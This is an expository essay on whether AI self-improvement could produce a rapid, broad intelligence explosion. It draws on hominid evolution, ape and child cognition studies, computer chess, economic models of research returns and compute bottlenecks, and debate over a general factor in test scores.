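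His second argument is based on the body's energy budget, about 20% of which goes to the brain. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour the brain that used less energy, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, where people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient, because each unit of money buys more light.

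Human brain size seems to have stopped increasing, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. The difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads may not fully explain this, since some people have above-average heads and their mothers survive. Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong recent selection for bigger brains, but he can't tell whether extra brain tissue stopped adding intelligence or extra intelligence stopped leading to more children. Only the first explanation would suggest a limit on what bigger AI systems can do.

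### Whether selection grew stronger

A steady pace of improvement shows steady returns only if the effort behind it was also steady. Thorstad raises this objection to Bostrom's use of the history of computer chips, and it also applies to the evolution of brains. Once hominids relied on intelligence to survive, competition among them probably depended more on intelligence and less on teeth or muscle. Stronger selection for intelligence could then have kept the pace steady even as returns fell.

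Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations in a population of size *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750 generations, or roughly 200,000 years for humans. So if improvements to the brain had become much less valuable, its evolution would have almost stopped.

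The formula, however, is about offspring rather than intelligence. A small gain in intelligence could bring many more children if everyone preferred the cleverest mate, and Yudkowsky concedes that such sexual selection would weaken his argument. Culture could have the same effect. A child who learns slightly faster than its siblings has far more to gain in a band that already knows how to make fire and poison arrows than in one that knows neither. Each mutation could therefore keep bringing many more offspring even while adding less and less to individual intelligence.

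He also thinks that if returns to intelligence had fallen steeply, other species would have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest. Humans have no near rivals in intelligence. This is fair evidence that some process got far ahead of its competitors, but that process could have been the growth of shared knowledge.

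### Gains that can happen only once

No single person could build a nuclear weapon from scratch. If humans surpass apes mainly because humans are numerous and can talk and write, then better brains explain less of the gap. The invention of language may also be a one-time gain.

Many anthropologists hold some version of this view. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* sets out the usual account, in which imitation and teaching give people skills they could not have invented alone, and each generation adds small improvements to its tools. The evidence that apes imitate and teach is weak. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individuals are not clever enough to survive on their own in most of the places where people live. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian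 interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless properly prepared, without following the full method that local Aboriginal people used. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as anyone, but they lacked this knowledge and died in a place where local people lived well.

A small mental improvement could have started this accumulation. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals pass on skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of learners lasts about 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) attempts. That is 10 attempts at 90%, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A modest gain in memory or attention might therefore be enough for a species that kept losing its inventions to start retaining most of them.

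Yudkowsky grants that hominids crossed thresholds of this kind. He says that in a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. But he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way past the threshold rather than 10% or 0.03%. People pass on skills slowly and badly through speech, while AI systems could transfer a complete skill or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also asks why the printing press, and the industrial revolution that followed, changed so much if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit. He considers the reply that going from no sharing to a little may be worth more than going from a little to a lot.

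A similar threshold might exist for generality, so that any mind at the human level can in principle understand anything. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He says humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, but avoids calling it general intelligence.

His answer is a good reason to expect large further gains. It gives much weaker support to the all-domains assumption, because copies can share only what at least one of them has learned. In Henrich's example, the missing knowledge came from generations of people living in one place and trying things out.

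### What natural selection favoured

In an influential 2018 reply to the hominid argument, which Ngo quotes at length, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that chimpanzees gain little from being good at technology or science, so evolution did not select for those abilities. Quite simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them. When hominids began to live in ways that rewarded those abilities, the abilities improved very fast. Christiano added that selection favors immediate benefits and acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains enormously.

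Christiano concludes that optimisation steadily improves whatever is being optimised, but can change everything else abruptly. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly rather than in a sudden jump. The rise could still be fast, and Ngo remarks that Christiano's own smooth scenario is much faster than any mainstream view.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope also attributes the jump in human abilities to causes specific to evolution. He criticises the idea that AI training will likewise produce an inner learning process that suddenly outpaces the training itself.

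Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of early neural networks, and people could make a similar mistake again. Developers also can't always specify what they want, so they may train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, as happened with the language model GPT-3. They would then resemble natural selection more than Christiano supposes.

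His reasoning counts against the all-domains assumption, because if only the abilities that developers optimise improve steadily, the others could improve early, late or not at all. But a defender of the assumption can reply, as Soares does, that natural selection never favoured rocket engineering, yet relatively few genetic changes separate brains capable of it from brains that can't count to thirty-seven. Such broad transfer is the best historical support for the idea that one improvement can raise many abilities.

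AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the hominid argument alongside several others for a sudden leap in AI. It measures the size of a leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Leaps of more than about ten years are rare in technology, and the group had verified only around five. The review finds the hominid argument weak because humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids at the things selection favoured, such as prospering physically and socially in the short term, and because human success may owe more to groups than to individual intelligence. It lists what could change this verdict, starting with evidence that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability.

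### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Testing took three to five hours per participant. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks covered communication, learning from others and understanding others' intentions. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

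| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging which tool will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, and the children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which children then use to absorb the rest of their culture's knowledge. The children did better on the physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause before acting, so they also mention that the human speciality may be broader than social skill: an understanding of hidden causes, including other people's intentions.

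Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that such comparisons confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had grown up among people who point at things, but most of the apes had not. The apes were also between 3 and 21 years old, so their ages did not overlap with the children's. In an earlier study of pointing, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged their scores with those of the other apes. If upbringing explains much of the social gap, a human toddler's inborn lead is smaller than it looks, and culture accounts for more of what people can do.

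On the other hand, the tie on physical tasks may understate humans' advantage, because a child of two and a half has many years of brain development ahead, while the average chimpanzee in the study was ten. Human adults would surely do better than the toddlers, but they have also absorbed culture for decades, and no ethical experiment could separate its effects from those of brain development.

Researchers have also compared chimpanzees and humans on a narrower ability, memory for numerals. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young. Numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen before blank squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The young chimpanzees did better than human adults, but the best of them, Ayumu, had practised, unlike the people. In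 Silberberg and Kearns's *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees also do worse with more numerals when nothing covers them, so not all errors in such tasks are failures of memory.

The evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans is therefore weak. Even a tie would be surprising, though, because we might expect humans to win easily, with brains four times as large and better algorithms. Results from one exceptional chimpanzee and two practised people can't establish much, but they are consistent with humans having a very large advantage in some abilities and a small one in others.

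### What differences between people show

Differences among people might show whether extra ability keeps improving results near the top of the human range. Brain size is weak evidence, since it correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain part of that correlation. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain was nowhere near twice the average size, but his scientific output was far more than twice the average.

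*Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) followed 2,409 people for more than 25 years. All had scored in the top 1% for their age on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by the age of 13. The researchers recorded each child's level, the sum of the mathematical and verbal scores, and tilt, the difference between them. A child with 600 in mathematics and 400 in verbal has the same level as a child with the reverse scores, but the opposite tilt.

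Level predicted how much these people accomplished, and tilt predicted in which fields. Those who leaned towards mathematics were more likely to hold patents or university posts in science and engineering, and those who leaned towards words were more likely to publish novels or teach the humanities. So even within the top 1%, more ability brought more achievement, but not equally in every field.

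This is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it seems. A person has time for only one or two careers, and someone with a slight preference for mathematics may never find out whether she could have written a good novel. An AI system that can run many copies of itself doesn't have to choose. Picking only children with very high scores also makes mathematical and verbal ability look less closely related than they are in the whole population.

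A 1999 chess game offers evidence on a separate question, whether many ordinary minds can replace an exceptional one. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a typical move drew about five thousand votes. Yudkowsky reports that the team played far better than its strongest individual members, but that Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves.

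The value of better or faster thinking also varies between sciences. Pure mathematicians need little besides time to think. Particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescopes, so astronomers who thought twice as fast might not make discoveries any sooner. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers, rather than instruments, limit the pace of work in most fields. He may be right about the present, but if a laboratory had unlimited researchers, its pace would soon be limited by the experiments themselves, such as how fast its cell cultures grow.

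### Computer chess

Chess allows a more exact estimate of returns because computing power and playing strength can both be measured. By a common rule of thumb, doubling the speed of a traditional chess program added 50 to 70 points to its Elo rating. At 60 points per doubling, a thousandfold increase in speed adds about 600 points. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so 600 points improve the odds about thirtyfold, far less than the thousandfold increase in speed.

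Better algorithms added much more. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Progress was not always smooth. AI Impacts identifies a jump in one list of chess ratings in 2007 worth a little over five years of earlier progress.

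Chess programs passed the best human players and kept improving for years without getting any better at medicine or writing software. Kasparov's brain, by contrast, did not evolve for chess, and he could also write a book about his games. The programs are therefore a counterexample to the idea that superhuman skill at a hard intellectual task must bring general ability with it. They are much weaker evidence about modern systems that learn, because programmers wrote most of the traditional chess programs by hand, and those programs could not learn anything else.

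### One species

Earth's history is a biased sample for judging how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to ask the question. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Nearly all of them fail. The few who succeed will have spent similar times on the easier and harder locks, so their times are almost no help in working out which locks were hard.

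He thinks the bias affects evidence from the distant past more than evidence from hominid evolution. He reasons that steps requiring extreme luck should be spread across the planet's whole history, so one is unlikely to fall within a given few million years. The evolution of humans from apes was therefore probably about as difficult as it looks. This answers one objection to the hominid argument, but the argument still rests on a single case. Larger brains, language, tools and bigger social groups all developed in one lineage, and each could have driven the others. Finding a second species that had become intelligent without language, for example, would do more to separate these causes than any further study of the same fossils.

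The hominid record is relevant mainly to whether improvement can sustain itself, and only for what it suggests about how hard further gains are to achieve. It is not evidence that AI can improve AI, since no hominid ever redesigned its own brain. It gives some support to the idea of one underlying ability, because brains that evolved for foraging could learn physics, although the comparisons with apes suggest that the improvement was uneven. As for whether gains reach every domain, people eventually advanced in nearly all of them, but at very different times even though their brains stayed much the same. For example, they took up farming about ten thousand years before they had antibiotics.

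## Economic models of self-improving AI and its bottlenecks

Economists can count the researchers behind each improvement in chips and computer programs. They have used these counts to estimate whether AI progress would speed up or slow down if AI did its own research. Most of this work is about AI software, meaning everything in a system except its hardware, such as the network's design, the training method and the training data.

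### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the example of a data centre with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, two researchers need 3 months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows down. If those doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. If this pattern continued, efficiency would in theory become infinite eight months after the start.

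Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more, because the workforce doubles each time. Improvements get harder to find in both cases.

The returns to research, r, put this in one number: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice as many researchers share that work. Each doubling therefore takes

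2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

r is the reinvestment multiplier counted in doublings. Each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of software, and each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce. Software keeps improving even when r is below 1, whereas in the simple case the total gain levelled off when k was below 1. The improvement becomes slower and slower, but the early doublings can still be quick. Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

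Most fields need ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite the best-known evidence, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which covers industries from agriculture to semiconductors. We can't tell from this pattern whether r is above 1, though people often take it as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Forethought puts r for AI chips at about 5, which means each doubling takes 15% more research than the last. Over 21 doublings, roughly what chips achieved between 1971 and 2014, the research needed per doubling would grow about eighteenfold. The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad describes is therefore what we would expect if r were far above 1.

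The economy as a whole seems to have much lower returns to research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) take their figures for research from Bloom and colleagues. In their model, cumulative research has to grow eightfold to double the stock of ideas, so r is one-third.

### How well anyone knows r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought found a median improvement of 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though Forethought warns readers not to trust this estimate much.

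It puts more weight on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. These are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4.

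Forethought then adjusts for what these figures miss. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better prompts and tools, which might double r. Counting new abilities, as well as more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Because companies made all this progress while their computing power was growing fast, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the uncertainty in the data. In the table above, the final range runs from a thousandfold gain in just over three months to one that takes 85 years.

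Other estimates are mostly close to 1. Davidson and Houlden, also at Forethought, estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI models, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and also reports Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Several of these estimates draw on the same few studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A small error in any of them could also move r to the other side of 1.

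The speed of progress doesn't reveal r either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model in which productive researchers can make rapid progress without any self-amplification, and improvements can begin to amplify themselves before progress visibly accelerates.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

If better software isn't enough to sustain an acceleration, better or more numerous chips might make up the difference. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, with estimates that it calls very rough:

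| Loop | Work that AI has to take over | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About three months, to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, chip makers and their suppliers | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
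| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years, to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The software loop can run entirely inside a data centre. Chip research is also mostly desk work, but its experiments are physical, and a new design is useless until a factory can make it. Automating chip production requires robots that can mine and transport raw materials, construct buildings and maintain machinery.

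Forethought takes an intelligence explosion very seriously, but it doesn't expect skill at AI research to carry over at once even to the design of AI chips. It expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, though both are highly technical. Chip specialists pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and AI companies have little data on their work because the specialists are employed elsewhere. Their tasks are also more varied and harder to check automatically than those in software research.

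The production loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

Loops can also sustain one another. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each unit of improvement in software leads to 0.6 further units in software and 0.5 in chips, and that each unit in chips leads to 0.6 further units in chips and 0.5 in software. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but if both started with equal gains, each round of gains would be 1.1 times the last. Forethought accordingly puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops.

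If software improvements alone can drive an intelligence explosion, it could begin with AI that is good at little besides AI research. If they can't, AI would first have to learn chip research, and perhaps mining and construction, so broad ability would be a condition for the explosion rather than a result of it. Even then, AI would need to do only the jobs that lead to more chips, which don't include caring for the sick or teaching children.

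### What a bottleneck does

A bottleneck is a part of a process that cannot be sped up and so limits the speed of the whole, like the slow tenth in Thorstad's argument. Suppose 90% of a research project is programming and analysis, and AI makes that part 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.109 of its original time, so it runs about 9 times faster. The other 10% of the work now takes up 92% of the time. Making the AI's part another ten times faster would speed up the project by only about 8%. If AI instead did 99% of the work 100 times faster, the project would run about 50 times faster than it did originally. Past a certain point, extending AI to more tasks therefore speeds up research much more than making it faster at the tasks it already does.

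The same thing happens when two inputs have to work together. Say that research output equals

2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B),

where A is the amount of thinking and B the number of experiments. With both at 1, output is 1. If A rises to 1,000 and B stays at 1, output only doubles. Doubling B as well would double output again.

How much a shortage of B matters depends on how well A can replace it, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of 0 means that the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as with buses and drivers, where a second driver is no help without a second bus. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. With the two inputs equally important, other elasticities give very different results:

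| Elasticity of substitution | Output when A rises from 1 to 1,000 and B stays at 1 | Output if A becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below 1, a shortage of experiments limits output however much thinking is done, while above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of exactly 1 to model technological progress in general. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70% of American spending on research and development. A thousandfold increase in thinking alone then raises research effort about 126-fold. But the 70% share comes from a period when people did all the thinking and it was expensive, so it may not hold once thinking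 is nearly free.

### Weak links in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones began much of the economics of this subject with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may limit the effect on growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Bottlenecks limit growth because essential tasks that are hard to improve take up a growing share of costs as other tasks become cheaper, just as the slow tenth of the research project took up 92% of the time.

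Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some part of the economy and nothing else changed. If that part now accounts for a share *s* of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, GDP rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. They also consider all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, their preferred value, and by half with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

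These gains are small because the set of automated tasks is held fixed, whereas historically it has grown. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same rate. This estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines took over and when.

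The March 2026 draft also simulates future growth. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Some versions of the business simulation assume that people always keep a few tasks, and others that machines eventually take over everything. Their eventual outcomes are completely different, but their growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If that is right, we might not be able to tell from decades of growth statistics whether any human tasks will last.

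The history of computing gives some support to this view. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop machine today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American economic growth stayed at around 2% a year. However, those computers needed people to decide what to calculate, and an AI that can make such decisions removes a weak link that faster chips did not.

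Economic output is also a poor measure of what AI can do. An AI could outperform every human mathematician and programmer yet barely change GDP, because people would still have to build houses. The weak links that slow growth don't prevent harm in the same way. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone who wants to cause damage needs to break only one link, and that a system superhuman only at software engineering could help to hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

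### Whether experiments would run short

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use today would each have a thousandth as much computing power. Probably the most important dispute about these economic models is whether this would stop a software explosion.

Forethought gives several reasons why limited computing power might not hold back AI research. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can test an idea on small models and predict how it will work on large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts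 and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer that question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so changes in how much of each the companies used should show how readily they replace one with the other. Using raw computing power as the measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would let abundant AI labour make up for scarce chips.

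But frontier models were growing too, so an experiment near the frontier needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured how many such experiments a company could run, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. A software explosion would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

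The two results differ because they assume different things about what makes an experiment useful. Forethought observes that if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. This helps only if such experiments still teach researchers something about much larger models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage, because they improve the frontier models as much as the experiments. Predicting from small models changes the long-run result only if the automated researchers can predict across a steadily wider gap in size.

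The data are too limited to show which view is right, since Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

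Sceptics have a stronger argument from evidence on past algorithms. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefit depends on how much computing power a model uses. If only the scale-independent part continued once the stock of chips stopped growing, Tadepalli's figures would imply an r of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. That figure is probably an underestimate, because researchers could still find improvements that work at the scale of existing large data centres. But the evidence suggests that estimates of r from years when computing power grew rapidly may be much too high for a period when it is not growing.

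Tadepalli's own model leaves out computing for experiments, so it can't resolve this dispute, but it does show two other conditions for a software explosion. AI would have to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and learn the remaining ones fast enough that people don't slow it down. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli says the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which conflicts with the common view that the last human tasks will be the main obstacle.

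Cunningham and colleagues test the whole self-improvement loop at once. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more research. For progress to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, though the figure is rising.

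A note for METR by two of the paper's authors lists shortages of data, experiments and computing power among the things that might make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To get better evidence, the paper suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

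### One number for ability

Even a firm estimate of r would be little help in judging whether gains reach every domain. Most of these models, like Bostrom's equation, use a single number for the state of AI and so can't describe uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues do separate narrow from broad ability, and they note that two major surveys of the literature, one by Trammell and Korinek and one by Jones, largely set the distinction aside. But they also use a single index when they put numbers into their own model. They find that this index has responded to computing power at a steady rate over a very wide range, but the benchmarks behind it don't test physical tasks, such as whether a robot can dress a wound.

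In Tadepalli's model, tasks differ only in length. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. He assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. This lets him convert growth in the time horizon into a share of work automated, and he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The assumption also rules out jaggedness, so if AI can do some week-long tasks but fails at certain ten-minute ones, the remaining human work will shrink more slowly than he calculates.

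Jones and Tonetti allow for more unevenness. In their model, machines start out much better at some tasks than at others, but new ideas then raise their productivity by the same percentage on every task. The model can show how weak links slow the economy, but not whether progress in programming leads to progress in nursing, because it assumes that machines improve equally fast at both.

Models with several linked sectors come closer to supporting the assumption that AI gains spread to every domain at once. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, abundant AI labour could boost technology outside AI and the production of goods if companies deploy it throughout the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add that growth would pay for more chips and generate more data, both of which improve AI further. These are plausible ways for gains to spread, but they depend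 on factories, customers and investment, so they would take longer than an intelligence explosion inside a data centre.

The published values of r also suggest that the same increase in research would bring more progress in some fields than in others. If cumulative research effort doubled ten times in every field, Epoch's estimates imply that chess programs would become 256 times as efficient and programs that check logical conditions 34 billion times as efficient. With Jones and Tonetti's r of one-third, the economy's stock of ideas would grow tenfold. The units aren't comparable, and no field is likely to keep the same r for so long, but a model that uses one r for every field leaves out differences of this size.

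## Whether AI test scores reflect one general ability

Economic models can use a single number for AI ability because the AI systems that do best on one benchmark usually do best on the others. If one ability produces all these scores, automated researchers that improved it would improve AI in every domain at once. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about the same pattern in people's test scores, and most of their arguments apply to AI.

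### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He thought that a single general ability caused this pattern. The correlation between scores on different mental tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

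The general factor (g) is the single statistical dimension that best summarises scores on many different tests. Researchers often look for it with principal component analysis. They rescale the tests so that scores on each have the same spread, then find the weighted sum of the tests that differs most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component. The more of the total variation it captures, the better one number can stand in for all the scores. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component's share is

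(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K.

If twelve tests are unrelated, the largest single factor accounts for 8% of the variation in scores, the same share as one test. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, it accounts for 54%. In people, the general factor, g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, and it predicts exam results, job performance and health. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that different sets of tests yield nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95.

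These are good reasons to think that g measures something, but they don't show that it measures a single ability. Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight, whatever caused those correlations. An inflation figure similarly summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them.

### Thomson's overlapping abilities

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

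Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities, and each test score is the sum of 500 of them chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities. If each ability varies equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests is 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5, which is about what psychologists find in people. The first component of twelve such tests would account for 54% of the variation, yet on average fewer than one of the 1,000 abilities would be used in all twelve.

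Whether progress on one of these tests spreads to another depends on which small abilities improve. A person who strengthens the 250 shared abilities does better on both tests, but strengthening the 250 that only the first test uses doesn't change her score on the second. The correlation between the tests was 0.5 in either case, so we can't use it to predict which kind of improvement a training programme will bring.

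Thomson worked out two tables of correlations for ten imaginary tests, one with a general factor and one without. The correlations differed by 0.016 on average. He calculated that a study would need more than a thousand people for its sampling errors to be that small. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares modern versions of Thomson's model and the general-factor theory and finds them statistically indistinguishable. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) explains that Thomson's model can produce the same patterns of correlation as a general factor, so more data of the same kind won't help tell them apart.

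*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that Thomson's view implies the correlations would vanish if each test measured only what it is supposed to measure. Nobody seems able to build such tests. A mathematics word problem, for example, also tests reading, whether a child or a language model is solving it.

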